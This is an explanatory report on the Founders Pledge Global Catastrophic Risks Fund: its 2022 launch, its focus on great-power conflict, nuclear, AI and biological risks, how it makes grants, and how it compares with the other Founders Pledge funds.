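# The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund: launch, structure and place among the Founders Pledge funds

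## What is the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, and why was it set up in 2022?

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) is a charitable fund that pays for work to prevent great-power war, nuclear war, severe pandemics and disasters involving advanced AI. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps technology entrepreneurs give their money away, launched it in October 2022. Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report* defines global catastrophic risks as those that could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. The fund started from the idea that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia makes several of these risks worse at once.

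### Founders Pledge and how its members give

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. It operates through registered nonprofits in the UK, the US and Germany and charges no membership fee, according to its *Our story*. Most people join before they are rich, promising to give away a share of their personal proceeds from selling their company or their stake in it. The minimum is 5% and the average is over 10%, according to the Founders Pledge *FAQ*. Members who already have money can pledge a fixed sum instead. In one example from Founders Pledge, a Californian founder expects $50 million from a sale and considers pledging 10%, or $5 million. The pledge is void if the company fails. After a sale, members can give the money to any nonprofit, including their own.

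Totals of money pledged are therefore forecasts, and they are much larger than the amounts given. At the fund's launch, Founders Pledge had over 1,700 members, who had pledged more than $8 billion and donated more than $800 million. The 2022 report listed 1,767 members and $839 million donated at year-end, but only $284 million in grants to working charities and funds. Part of that gap probably exists because many wealthy people move money into a charitable account first and choose the charities later.

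Founders Pledge now has over 2,300 members in more than 45 countries. Pledges had passed $11.5 billion by April 2025, and it counted $1.5 billion in new pledges in all of 2025. Its figures for money donated differ. *Funding high-impact global change*, with data as of March 2026, gives over $1.7 billion, while *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of*, a look back at 2025, gives over $2 billion.

The charitable account is usually a donor-advised fund, or DAF. The donor gives cash or shares and gets the tax relief immediately. The host charity then legally owns the money, and the donor recommends where it should go, with no deadline for doing so. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) complain in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that more than $300 billion sits in American DAFs, that only about a quarter of it goes out each year, and that some of that quarter merely moves to another DAF.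 American private foundations, by contrast, must distribute at least 5% of their assets annually. David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which runs its own DAFs. The article's remedy, DAF providers that go out and find good grants, closely resembles what Founders Pledge offers.

The GCR Fund is a pooled fund, which combines money from many donors. A fund manager, who at Founders Pledge is usually a researcher, decides which projects to propose for grants. Donors choose the cause and leave the choice of charities to the manager.

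### The launch

Christian Ruhl, the Founders Pledge researcher who became the fund's manager, announced it on 26 October 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their giving to do as much good as possible. Writing as christian.r (2022), in *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, Ruhl named five areas of work:

- war between great powers, such as a US-China clash over Taiwan or a US-Russia war;
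- nuclear war, especially new threats to stability such as weaknesses in the systems that command and control the weapons;
- AI, from autonomous weapons to "transformative" systems powerful enough to remake society;
- biological catastrophes, whether from natural pandemics, laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens;
- emerging threats from new technologies and in new domains.

The fund would also pay for field-building and for new ways of studying these risks, such as probabilistic forecasting and experimental wargames. Across this work, Ruhl especially emphasized international stability and relations between great powers, partly because international security was what the team knew best in 2022. Ruhl expected the fund's range to widen as the team grew.

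When Founders Pledge announced the fund, it was raising money from both members and outside donors, and it directed readers to the public donation sites every.org and Giving What We Can. The 2022 impact report describes the Founders Pledge funds as a way for "our members" to pool their resources, which could suggest that the fund was at first open only to members. The confusion may come from the Founders Pledge DAFs, which are restricted to members and partners.

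Ruhl listed eight things that a pooled fund would let Founders Pledge do. It could work with organisations to shape their plans (active grantmaking), seed new organisations, and commit money for several years so that projects spend less time fundraising. It could fill gaps too small for traditional philanthropy to notice, and combine gifts for projects too big for one donor. It could also partner with other funders, make grants on the advice of outside experts and policymakers, and move quickly when a political opportunity is about to close.

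Not all eight need a pooled fund. Founders Pledge had already helped to seed the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university institute that studies frontier military technologies and opened in 2022. According to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the fund's own allocations started in 2023, so the lab's seed money probably came from another source. The case for a pool is stronger when speed matters, because the money is already there, and when the recipient wants many backers. Ruhl singled out the second situation, noting that some grantees prefer several donors and that a varied list of supporters can send the public a signal about an organisation that a single rich patron cannot.

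How the fund would differ from other funders is harder to establish. The announcement referred readers to a Fund Prospectus, which is not among the documents on the fund's current page. The announcement itself said only that Founders Pledge was in touch with longtermist grantmakers and might co-fund projects with them, and that the fund would complement the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use much later. *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, a Founders Pledge page from 2026, explains more fully that the fund goes where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular actors. This later rationale may not match the prospectus. The contrast with large funders also needs qualifying, because one of them, Open Philanthropy, helped to build Founders Pledge. Its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* records three grants totalling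 $5.2 million for Founders Pledge's general costs.

### Why start with great powers?

The fund drew on earlier research by Founders Pledge. The older of two reports, the *Great power conflict report*, treats the United States, China, Russia and probably India as this century's great powers, meaning states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them. It calls conflict between them a "risk factor", roughly as high blood pressure is a risk factor for several diseases.

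Tension between rival powers makes war more likely, and a nuclear war could bring down civilisation or leave the survivors too weak to cope with the next pandemic. Tension also does harm in peacetime, because rivals who fear falling behind take more chances with new technology and cooperate less on problems that neither can solve alone. The report describes five pathways to catastrophe: failures of global cooperation, technological disaster, nuclear war, a totalitarian regime that becomes permanent, and war followed by some further disaster. The first two can happen without a war. When the researchers put rough probabilities on each step, most of the danger came from failed cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI.

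Stephen Clare, a former Founders Pledge researcher, sorted the routes more simply in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022): tension can worsen other risks, a war can itself be the catastrophe, or a war can combine with another risk to cause one. Nedal's *Risks from great power competition* offers outside support for the peacetime part of the argument, linking the rivalry to the possible breakdown of the international agreements that limit nuclear weapons.

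The report puts the chance of a great-power war on the scale of the Second World War or larger at about one in three over the next hundred years. This figure is an average of three models, weighted by the researchers' judgement. The first assumes that major wars continue at the modern rate of about two a century. The second assumes a war of some size roughly every two years, with a death rate drawn from a Pareto distribution, so most wars are small and a very few are thousands of times deadlier than average. The third assumes that war has become considerably less likely since 1945.

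The estimate depends heavily on how the models are weighted. If major wars arrive independently at a rate of two a century, the chance of at least one in a hundred years is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. For the combined estimate to be one in three, the other two models must carry most of the weight, and at least one of them must give a much lower number. Someone who doubts that the peace since 1945 reflects a lasting change should put the risk higher. Clare (2023) later did so in *Great power conflict*, giving a 45% chance of a great-power conflict this century.

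A risk can be high without a charity being able to reduce it. The report bases its recommendation on a search for neglected work that is unlikely to backfire, since a clumsy intervention between nuclear powers could make matters worse. It found nuclear issues fairly well funded compared with emerging technologies, but one method, Track II diplomacy, highly neglected. A Track II dialogue brings together people from rival countries who do not speak for their governments, such as scientists, businesspeople and retired officials. They share information and work on common problems, which is most useful when official channels are strained or cut. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials also take part. The 2026 programme page estimates that philanthropic funding for such talks involving the United States totals just $1 million to $4 million a year.

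The sum may be that small because donors have overlooked a bargain, or because they looked and doubted that the talks change anything. Founders Pledge's follow-up study, *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, accepts that geopolitical outcomes are hard to affect but holds that progress on specific issues seems possible. Clare's 2023 profile also expresses uncertainty about how much new efforts can add, given how many governments and diplomats already work on the problem. The claim that talks make rivalry less dangerous looks like the weakest step in the case for the fund, because it is much harder to believe than the claim that rivalry is dangerous.

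Brookings (2025) raises a different worry, that Washington's fixation on great-power conflict is obscuring other existential threats, especially from AI. This criticism of the American strategic debate only partly applies to the fund, which is concerned with rivalry largely because it affects AI and biosecurity. It applies more to the stronger claims Founders Pledge has made since. In 2022 Ruhl wrote that international stability shapes "a number of" the biggest risks, but Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* on the fund says that every potentially catastrophic challenge requires international cooperation. That goes too far, because a country can stockpile masks or tighten its own laboratory safety without other countries' help, and Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page gives protective equipment as an example of what the fund might support.

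In May 2022, five months before the launch, Founders Pledge published the second report, Ruhl's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which applies the great-power argument to one technology. The report focuses less on "killer robots" that hunt civilians than on how automated forces affect a crisis between states. Decisions speed up, operators trust the machine too readily, and complicated systems fail in ways that the other side may read as an attack. The report advises donors to fund confidence-building measures among the few states most likely to use the weapons, rather than a treaty ban, which it considers less achievable than the alternatives. These modest arrangements, such as notifications or agreed rules of conduct, make accidents and misreadings less likely without requiring anyone to disarm.

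### One fund for two kinds of donor

The announcement's main example of a possible grant, taken from that report, is helping to develop an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a set of understandings about military AI. The name recalls the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules for close encounters between their ships and aircraft. The idea appealed to Ruhl because it would lower the risk from weapons that armies are already acquiring and give governments a starting point for governing far more powerful AI later.

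Ruhl used the example to argue that the fund suits both longtermists and non-longtermists. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral aims. Ruhl wrote that someone who rejects this view may still want to prevent the deaths of millions of people now living, and that some of this work passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

In its 2022 impact report, Founders Pledge expects an $11,000 grant for mosquito nets in Guinea to avert ten deaths, or one for every $1,100. At that rate, $250,000 would save about 227 lives. By this rough calculation, a dialogue grant of the same size would match the nets if it lowered the chance of a war that kills 100 million people by about one in 440,000. The required reduction is so small that the claim that the grant could match the nets is not absurd. But nobody can measure such a small change, so the donor has to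 trust the manager's judgement in a way that a buyer of mosquito nets does not.

The two groups may not want the same grants. Suppose one grant cuts the chance of a war that kills 100 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, and another cuts the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of a point. With eight billion people alive, the first saves 100,000 lives on average and the second 80,000. A donor who counts only people alive today should pick the first, but a longtermist should readily pick the second, because extinction also prevents all future lives. Permanent totalitarian rule divides them further, since it might kill comparatively few people and still ruin the future.

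Longtermists and donors who care only about the present disagree less than this suggests. If war deaths follow a distribution with a very long tail, the worst wars account for much of the expected toll, so donors who care only about the present should worry about them too. Founders Pledge's guide to *Global catastrophic biological risks* similarly argues that the worst possible pandemics are disproportionately bad and disproportionately neglected, so money spent on them may go further. The two groups should agree on most work to prevent nuclear war. They are more likely to disagree about AI, where a longtermist may care most about systems that do not yet exist.

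Giving What We Can listed the fund as taking a "balanced approach" to existential and catastrophic risks. The fund's current page describes a less even balance, with special consideration for threats that could cut short humanity's future and a preference for solutions that are workable today. Ruhl said from the beginning that some grants would mainly address near-term risks and others mainly longtermist concerns. Because the money is pooled, donors who favor one kind of grant also fund the other.

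## How does a donation become a grant, and who decides?

A donor to the GCR Fund decides only whether to give and how much. The fund manager then chooses the grants, and the trustees of Founders Pledge, or senior staff acting for them, approve each one.

### From the gift to the manager's choice

Members usually give from their DAF, through the Founders Pledge app. Everyone else can give through every.org or Giving What We Can, or from a DAF at another charity. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Funds*, nobody can take a contribution back or move it to another account. A member who gives from a DAF therefore gives up the right to recommend where the money goes.

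Managers generally review possible grants every quarter, but they can act sooner if a promising project cannot wait. How much they spend depends on the fund's balance and the projects available. Founders Pledge tells donors that the fund often grants their money within the year, but it sets no deadline.

The fund's every.org page, *Founders Pledge: Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, lists six criteria for grants:

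- counterfactual impact, meaning what the grant would achieve beyond what would have happened anyway;
- collaboration with trusted partners;
- avoiding harm and information hazards, which are true facts that could help someone do damage, such as how to make a virus spread more easily;
- filling funding gaps;
- the strengths of the organisation;
- time-sensitive opportunities and "policy windows", the short periods when officials are open to a change.

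The list has no weights or scores, so it shows what managers consider more clearly than how they choose. Some of the criteria also conflict. A manager who relies on trusted partners will tend to fund people the team already knows, but the fund also promises seed money for novel projects. And a manager who finds a good project with a funding gap has reason to ask why other funders passed on it.

The rules on applications seem to have changed. According to the every.org page, which is undated but probably older, charities should not send unsolicited requests. The 2026 version of the Founders Pledge funds page has a link for applying, and staff now accept and review requests for funding. An open form should help managers find people they would miss if they looked for projects only through existing contacts.

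### Legal approval

After the manager chooses a recipient, another team, Philanthropic Services, carries out due diligence on it, makes sure that the grant fits Founders Pledge's charitable purposes, and recommends the grant for approval. According to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024, either the trustees or senior staff with delegated authority approve every grant. Internal documents set the thresholds for delegation, and staff take high-risk or novel decisions to the trustees.

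Those thresholds are not in the accounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether a typical grant from the fund, of a few hundred thousand dollars, goes to the board. Some probably do because of their subject. A grant for talks with Russian and Chinese nuclear experts, for example, could count as high-risk whatever its size.

Unpaid trustees govern Founders Pledge Ltd, the British charity that controls the American and German ones. Open Charities' *Founders Pledge Ltd* lists six trustees, with Vikrant Bhargava as chair. They leave daily operations to the chief executive and staff. Charlotte Monico moved up from chief operating officer to chief executive and Goldberg became president, as Goldberg announced in *Change and Continuity* in January 2026.

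Due diligence can establish that a recipient is genuine and that a charity may lawfully fund it, but not whether a particular dialogue will make war less likely. It seems to be mainly the manager who makes that judgment. Founders Pledge consults outside experts and other charity evaluators but does not describe any of them as having a veto. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, by contrast, has its own management committee.

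### Who pays the running costs?

Founders Pledge promises that 100% of contributions to the fund go to grants. It raises money separately for its own work, including paying its researchers. In 2024 the whole organisation spent £7.3 million on this work and had an average of 55 employees. According to the accounts, members gave a little over 53% of the separately raised money that year and non-members gave the other 47%.

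Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* gives a lower figure for the members' share, "over 30%" of operating expenses in the same year. That figure dates from April 2025, five months before the trustees signed the accounts, so it may be an early estimate.

Outside foundations have given a good deal of money over the years. Open Philanthropy lists five grants for general support totaling about $11 million, including the $5.2 million from 2018. Donors to the GCR Fund therefore benefit from research that others pay for, but any estimate of how much good the fund does per dollar should count the salaries too.

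The accounts allow a partial check on the 100% promise. Charities keep restricted money, which donors gave for a particular purpose, separate from general money. The accounting policy allows Founders Pledge to charge the cost of administering a restricted fund to that fund, which the every.org page rules out. In 2024, though, restricted spending and grants to institutions were both £148,893,990, so none of the restricted spending went on staff.

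This is not conclusive, for two reasons. Restricted spending exceeded grants by about £489,000 in 2023, and Founders Pledge moved £5.3 million from restricted to general funds in 2024. It says the transfer was made to bring the books into line with DAF balances. The accounts do not divide either sum by fund, so neither is evidence that GCR donors paid for overheads.

The promise also covers only Founders Pledge's own overheads. Part of a grant may pay for the grantee's overheads, such as rent and accounting. In a joint call for proposals in 2025, Founders Pledge set no hard limit on these indirect costs but preferred them to be low.

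### Paying for a project with other people

In the simplest case, the fund pays for the whole grant from its own balance. But Founders Pledge described it at launch as a "philanthropic co-funding vehicle", and much of the money its managers direct belongs to someone else.

Members sometimes add their own money to the fund's. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, six members and the fund together gave $550,000 to fill an urgent gap and enable the launch of Global Shield, an advocacy organisation that presses governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind. Founders Pledge does not say how they split the total, but the fund's grants for all of 2023, the year Global Shield launched, came to $322,170. Unless the fund made some of its payments later, members must have given at least about $228,000.

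In September 2024 Global Shield held a summit on the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, an American law. Members of Congress attended, along with people from the federal disaster agency FEMA and the research institute RAND. RAND then published an assessment of catastrophic risks, which became the basis for a Department of Homeland Security report to Congress. Founders Pledge describes these events in order, but that does not show that the summit influenced either document. Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a new review of the plans for keeping government running in a disaster. This result is easier to credit to the grant because Global Shield was directly involved.

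The money for an advised grant never enters the fund. The managers find and assess the project, and an outside donor makes the final decision and pays. The trustees of Founders Pledge presumably have nothing to approve. Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks* gives the example of the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute that ran the only US-China dialogue specifically about strategic nuclear issues. It lost its US government funding in 2019 and had not hosted the talks in person since. In 2023 the managers advised on a grant that allowed the meetings to resume.

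In 2023, outside donors made $5.51 million in grants on catastrophic risks on the managers' advice, about 17 times what the fund granted. The managers therefore influenced much more money through advice than through the fund in that first year. It is unclear how much of this giving they caused, because a philanthropist who wants advice on nuclear risk may well have given to something similar anyway. Across all its funds, Founders Pledge counted $6.5 million of giving by individuals on its managers' advice. If the two figures count the same thing, about 85% of that total concerned catastrophic risks.

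### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

In 2025 the fund joined a more formal arrangement, a consortium of funders working to reduce nuclear dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) reports up to $10.2 million in launch support, including up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie, a large private foundation. The other initial funders were Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor.

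The consortium's funders share an application process, not a pooled fund like the GCR Fund, although Founders Pledge describes the consortium as pooling resources. According to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, each funder keeps full control of its own reviews and decisions. Each also issues its own grant agreement. Matching money goes to proposals that several funders support.

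That process began in June 2025 with Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025). Applicants could ask for $50,000 to $750,000 over two years and first submitted a note of up to 1,000 words. Every member assessed every note. Outside experts then reviewed fuller versions of the selected proposals. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reports that there were 472 proposals. Twelve won funding, sharing $5.44 million.

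The fund's part in this was small. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists Founders Pledge as a supporter of just one project, run by Inter Mediate, a group that includes former diplomats and arranges private channels between rival states. The $440,000 project covers four pairs of countries: the US and China, India and Pakistan, India and China, and the US and North Korea. Carnegie paid $400,000, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026), which leaves $40,000 for the fund.

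The fund paid less than 1% of the round's $5.44 million, while Carnegie's eight grants made up about 55%. Founders Pledge also helped found the consortium and read the proposals, and that work may have been worth more than the fund's $40,000. The round's total is a poor guide to the fund's own spending.

A second round opened in April 2026 with larger grants of up to $1 million over three years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) limits grantees' indirect costs to 15% for all funders and states that the funders need not agree on which projects to support. It schedules decisions for late autumn or winter 2026.

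### From research to grant: how to end a nuclear war

The fund's $400,000 grant for research on ending a nuclear war is an example of active grantmaking. It began with an argument in Ruhl's research that philanthropists focused too heavily on preventing the first nuclear explosion and neglected ways to limit the damage if prevention failed. Specialists call the period after an explosion "right of boom" because it falls to the right of the explosion on a timeline.

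Suppose two countries have each fired a few nuclear weapons and both governments now want to stop. Each has to reach the other over networks that the explosions may have damaged, believe the message it receives, and make its own forces obey a ceasefire. If any of these steps fails, a war that killed hundreds of thousands could grow into one that kills hundreds of millions. Better communications would help however the war began, so funding them gives donors who already pay for prevention some protection if prevention fails.

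Founders Pledge's report on nuclear risk considers several explanations for why this work is neglected. Grantees may not be interested in it, or funders and think tanks may follow the priorities of governments. The report includes a cost-effectiveness analysis and proposes new right-of-boom research as one of its sample projects. Ruhl also studied crisis hotlines between governments and why they can fail.

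Ruhl's team then took the idea to Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) and worked directly with him on a proposal. The other partner was Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. AEI may have been a useful choice while Republicans held the White House, though Founders Pledge does not give this as the reason.

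Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes a one-year project on communications, how to end wars, and "dead hand" systems, which are meant to launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack has killed the country's leaders. The researchers are to study how communications work in a nuclear environment and how AI agents might affect negotiations, and to press for changes to command and control systems. CNS appears among the links in the fund's mid-2025 report, so the manager had probably decided on the grant by then.

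One objection to such work is that it might make a small nuclear war look manageable, and leaders who think they can stop a nuclear war may be more willing to start one. The fund's criterion of avoiding harm ought to cover this danger, but no research project can test it directly. The opposite danger seems at least as serious, because leaders who have no way to stop a war may feel they have to fire everything at once.

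The work may also be less neglected than it was. In 2025 the consortium called for proposals on limiting and ending wars, and in the first round it gave $650,000 to New America, a think tank, for a project on restoring deterrence after it has failed. Founders Pledge was a member of the consortium, so Ruhl's argument may have contributed to this. Now that there is other funding, a second grant like the one to CNS and AEI would probably add less than the first.

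Active grantmaking can also make it harder for a manager to judge a proposal impartially, because the manager may have helped write it. Due diligence on the recipient does not replace a second opinion on the idea. The consortium sends selected proposals to outside experts. Founders Pledge also consults experts, but it has not described any independent review of the CNS-AEI project.

### Who has run the fund?

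The lead has changed at least twice since 2025. Ruhl ran the fund from its launch and was still its manager in April 2025, when Carnegie quoted Ruhl in announcing the consortium. The sources conflict on what happened next. According to Open Philanthropy's staff profile *Christian Ruhl*, Ruhl started a biosecurity job there in June 2025, but the fund's 2025 report calls Ruhl "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026".

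The June date is more believable, because an employer should know when its own staff started. The phrase in the fund's report would fit that date if the years were meant to be 2024 and part of 2025. Ruhl could also have kept a role at the fund after changing jobs, but neither organisation mentions one.

The next lead was Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist by training who had worked as a US diplomat and as a program director at the US National Academies. Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* introduced her as the new head of the whole GCR Program, and Founders Pledge's *Latest news* dates the announcement to 27 January 2026. It is unclear who was in charge between June and the announcement, although Prescott may have started before it.

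By July 2026 the Founders Pledge programme page no longer listed Prescott. It listed Matt Lerner as Program Lead, Sammy Martin as researcher and Eli Sepulveda as research assistant. Lerner, a quantitative social scientist, became head of research at Founders Pledge in 2021. Martin joined in 2025 after working on forecasts of catastrophic AI risks.

Donors rely on the manager's judgement, which now comes from different people than in 2022. The 2022 team specialised in international security, whereas the one full researcher in July 2026 had a background mostly in AI. The strategy still puts cooperation between great powers first.

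### What the audited accounts leave out

The accounting firm Crowe audited the 2024 accounts and gave them a clean opinion. The accounts cover Founders Pledge as a group and do not show how much the GCR Fund holds, because all restricted money appears on one line, the "Pledge fulfilment fund". This stood at £111.7 million at the end of 2024. A note defines it as pledges from members that are waiting for due diligence on a recipient, which does not describe a gift that a non-member made to the GCR Fund through every.org.

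The list of grants does not show the GCR Fund's grants separately either. It names only larger recipients, groups all grants under £645,000 together, and combines money from members' DAFs with money from the pooled funds. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for example, received £2.1 million in 2024, but a reader cannot tell how much of it, if any, came from the GCR Fund. The only figures for the fund's own income, grants and balance are the unaudited ones that Founders Pledge publishes in its impact reports.

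Most of the fund's money arrived in 2025, after the period these accounts cover. In June 2026, the Charity Commission's *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd*, on the official register for England and Wales, still listed 2024 as the latest year. Unless Founders Pledge changes the format of its accounts, the 2025 accounts will not show the fund's balance either.

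## How does it differ from the other Founders Pledge funds?

Founders Pledge opened four lasting funds between 2020 and 2022, and the GCR Fund came last. The funds work in much the same way, but they differ greatly in size and in how fast they spend. The Patient Philanthropy Fund (PPF) is the closest to the GCR Fund in purpose because it addresses many of the same dangers, but it saves nearly all its money for later.

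### From two funds to four

According to an EA Forum entry on Founders Pledge, the Global Health and Development Fund and the Climate Change Fund (now the Climate Fund) opened in 2020, followed by the PPF in 2021 and the GCR Fund in 2022.

Founders Pledge has also run short-lived funds for emergencies. Its *Our unique ingredients* mentions a COVID-19 fund that raised and distributed $4.6 million before closing in 2021. In February 2025, after the US government froze most of its foreign aid, Founders Pledge opened the Rapid Response Fund with The Life You Can Save, another nonprofit. Founders Pledge's *Improving global health and development* reports that the fund raised over $13 million from more than 1,300 donors before closing in August, and estimates that the grants will save 4,718 lives, or about one for every $2,800.

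The Catalytic Impact Fund followed in September 2025. It looks for small grants that change a larger system, such as help for African health ministries that need to find savings after the aid cuts. Ravelo (2025), in *Philanthropic initiative launches long-term fund to replace USAID stopgap*, reported that it replaced the Rapid Response Fund. But Founders Pledge writes that it "evolved" the existing Global Health and Development Fund into the new one, which explains why the older fund is missing from the 2026 list. Both accounts can be true, because the Catalytic Impact Fund took over from the Rapid Response Fund as the place for new gifts and is also the 2020 Global Health and Development Fund with a new name and a narrower strategy. An Animal Welfare Fund has also disappeared from the list, without an obvious successor.

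| Fund | Aim | When it spends | Who manages it | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Fund | Neglected ways to cut emissions | Within a year of receiving a gift, above a $10 million floor | Johannes Ackva | $50.5 million at the end of 2025 |
| Catalytic Impact Fund | Lasting improvements in global health and poverty | As projects arise | Katrina Sill | $10.5 million received and $1.3 million granted in 2025 |
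| GCR Fund | Preventing global catastrophes | As projects arise, often within a year | The GCR Program team, under Matt Lerner | $7.5 million in December 2025 |
| PPF | Protecting the long-term future | After years, decades or centuries, apart from small yearly grants | A five-person committee | $3.2 million in November 2026 |
| Rapid Response Fund (closed) | Filling gaps left by US aid cuts | Within months | Founders Pledge with The Life You Can Save | Over $13 million raised |

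### The Climate Fund's head start

The Climate Fund granted $38.8 million in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment*. That is about 23 times the $1.7 million that the GCR Fund granted, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report*.

Most of the difference in size comes from two gifts to the Climate Fund. Founders Pledge's *40 million more ways to tackle the climate crisis* describes a fund that received nearly $5 million in its first year and had reached $14 million, from roughly 2,000 donors, by its third. An anonymous donor gave $40 million in April 2024. Founders Pledge's *$50M Anonymous Donation To Climate Fund Bolsters Credibility* (2025) announced another anonymous gift, of $50 million, in June 2025. Together the two gifts make up about three-quarters of the $117.4 million the fund has received, so one very rich donor concerned about nuclear war could probably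 close much of the gap.

The 2024 donor also seems to have helped pay Founders Pledge's overheads. The audited accounts describe an eight-figure gift, of which 95.2% went to the Climate Fund and 4.8% to operating expenses. Those shares are consistent with a gift of $42 million, including $2 million for Founders Pledge's own expenses.

A large balance lets a fund manager respond quickly to big problems. In March 2025, Breakthrough Energy, a major funder of energy policy work, suddenly closed its policy programme. In less than a month, the Climate Fund granted $3.5 million to a new organisation that kept some of the former staff at work. That grant was more than the GCR Fund had received in total by the end of 2024.

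In 2025, Founders Pledge also committed the Climate Fund to spending all new money above the $10 million floor within a year, a rule the GCR Fund does not have.

### A savings account for humanity

The PPF is a special trust, so Founders Pledge Ltd, a British charity, holds the money for one purpose without setting up a separate legal entity. The charity is the sole trustee but has handed all management of the fund to a committee. The members are the economists Eva Vivalt and Philip Trammell, the investor Luke Ding, Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy and Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, who led the creation of the fund while at Founders Pledge. Ding also sits on the board of Founders Pledge, so the committee is not wholly separate from the charity.

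The GCR Fund relies on a small staff team that can change its priorities from year to year. The Patient Philanthropy Fund (PPF) has a committee, which makes sense because the fund may outlast everyone who now works for it, and its managers have to preserve its purpose as well as choose grants.

The money is invested in a low-cost fund that tracks shares around the world. Each year the committee also grants less than 1% of the total, mainly for practice. The four grants so far add up to about $12,000. The first three went to an analysis of nuclear security funding, another catastrophic-risk fund, and British policy work on AI and biotechnology. The latest, $5,393 in September 2025, went to METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.

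Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists the fund's balance as $3,249,320 (£2,406,904) in November 2026. This is well short of the $10 million that Founders Pledge had hoped to reach "within the next couple of years", according to its *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), when the balance was £1.99 million. At $10 million, the fund would add new kinds of investment.

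Founders Pledge intends the PPF to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years, in late 2031, if it has at least $10 million by then. To reach $10 million by that date, the fund would have to grow by about 25% a year from gifts and returns combined. With returns of 7% a year and no gifts, it would reach $10 million around 2043 and $100 million in the late 2070s. The fund's current page mentions the ten-year limit but not the $10 million minimum, so it is unclear what will happen if the fund has less than that in late 2031.

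New gifts to the PPF may have nearly stopped in 2024. The British charity's audited accounts show £2.06 million in listed investments at the end of that year. This is probably the PPF's money, because the holding closely matched the fund's reported size in both 2023 and 2024. The charity added only £29,716 to these investments during 2024, whereas donors gave the PPF £242,000 in 2023.

The PPF has also lost Giving What We Can's recommendation. According to the platform's page *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators that its own researchers have investigated and chosen to rely on. The platform still accepts gifts for the fund, and the change is not a judgement on the fund's quality.

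### Should a donor give now or later?

Soon after the GCR Fund opened, Founders Pledge explained how to choose between it and the Patient Philanthropy Fund in *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*. The choice depends on the donor's beliefs about investment returns, the timing of catastrophic risks, the moral weight of future people and how much money a future crisis might require.

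High returns favour the PPF. Founders Pledge points out that American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, enough to double money roughly every decade. It also describes a gift growing 750,000-fold, which would take about 200 years at that rate. However, the fund's global shares may not match the American record, and it would be risky for a committee to promise to keep to one purpose for so long.

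Near-term dangers favour the GCR Fund, provided grants can reduce them now. As a simple model, suppose savings grow by 7% a year, and each year the chance to help has a probability p of disappearing, because the catastrophe has happened or the danger has passed. On average, a dollar saved for a year then does as much good as 1.07 × (1 − p) dollars given today, so waiting is better only if p is below about 6.5%. At 6.5%, the chance to help has about even odds of disappearing within ten years. On these assumptions, a donor who thinks the decisive period will probably be over within a decade should give now.

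The model slightly understates the case for the PPF. Later donors may know about better projects, and the committee doesn't have to fix a date in advance, so it can spend early if it sees the decisive period coming. That flexibility only helps if the committee recognises the period soon enough, and it has not yet found a need that it thought called for a large grant.

Founders Pledge also suggests that donors who strongly prioritise helping people alive today may prefer the GCR Fund. But caring equally about future people does not by itself favour the PPF, because someone who cares about people in the year 2300 also has strong reason to prevent human extinction in 2030.

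Finally, some future crisis might require hundreds of millions of dollars at once, and Founders Pledge calls the PPF an "insurance policy" against this. The PPF is still far too small for that, and holds less than the GCR Fund did in December 2025. The aid cuts also showed that donors can give quickly once a crisis is visible, since the Rapid Response Fund raised its $13 million in about six months. Saved money is most useful in a crisis that moves too fast for fundraising or that most donors do not recognise.

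### Alex, Bo and Carol

Founders Pledge illustrates the choice with three imaginary donors. Alex thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon and will use much the same methods as today's systems, with more computing power. Alex is fairly optimistic about current safety research and expects agreements on military AI, such as confidence-building measures between the US and China, to help govern more powerful systems later. Alex gives 80% to the GCR Fund and 20% to the PPF in case some of this is wrong.

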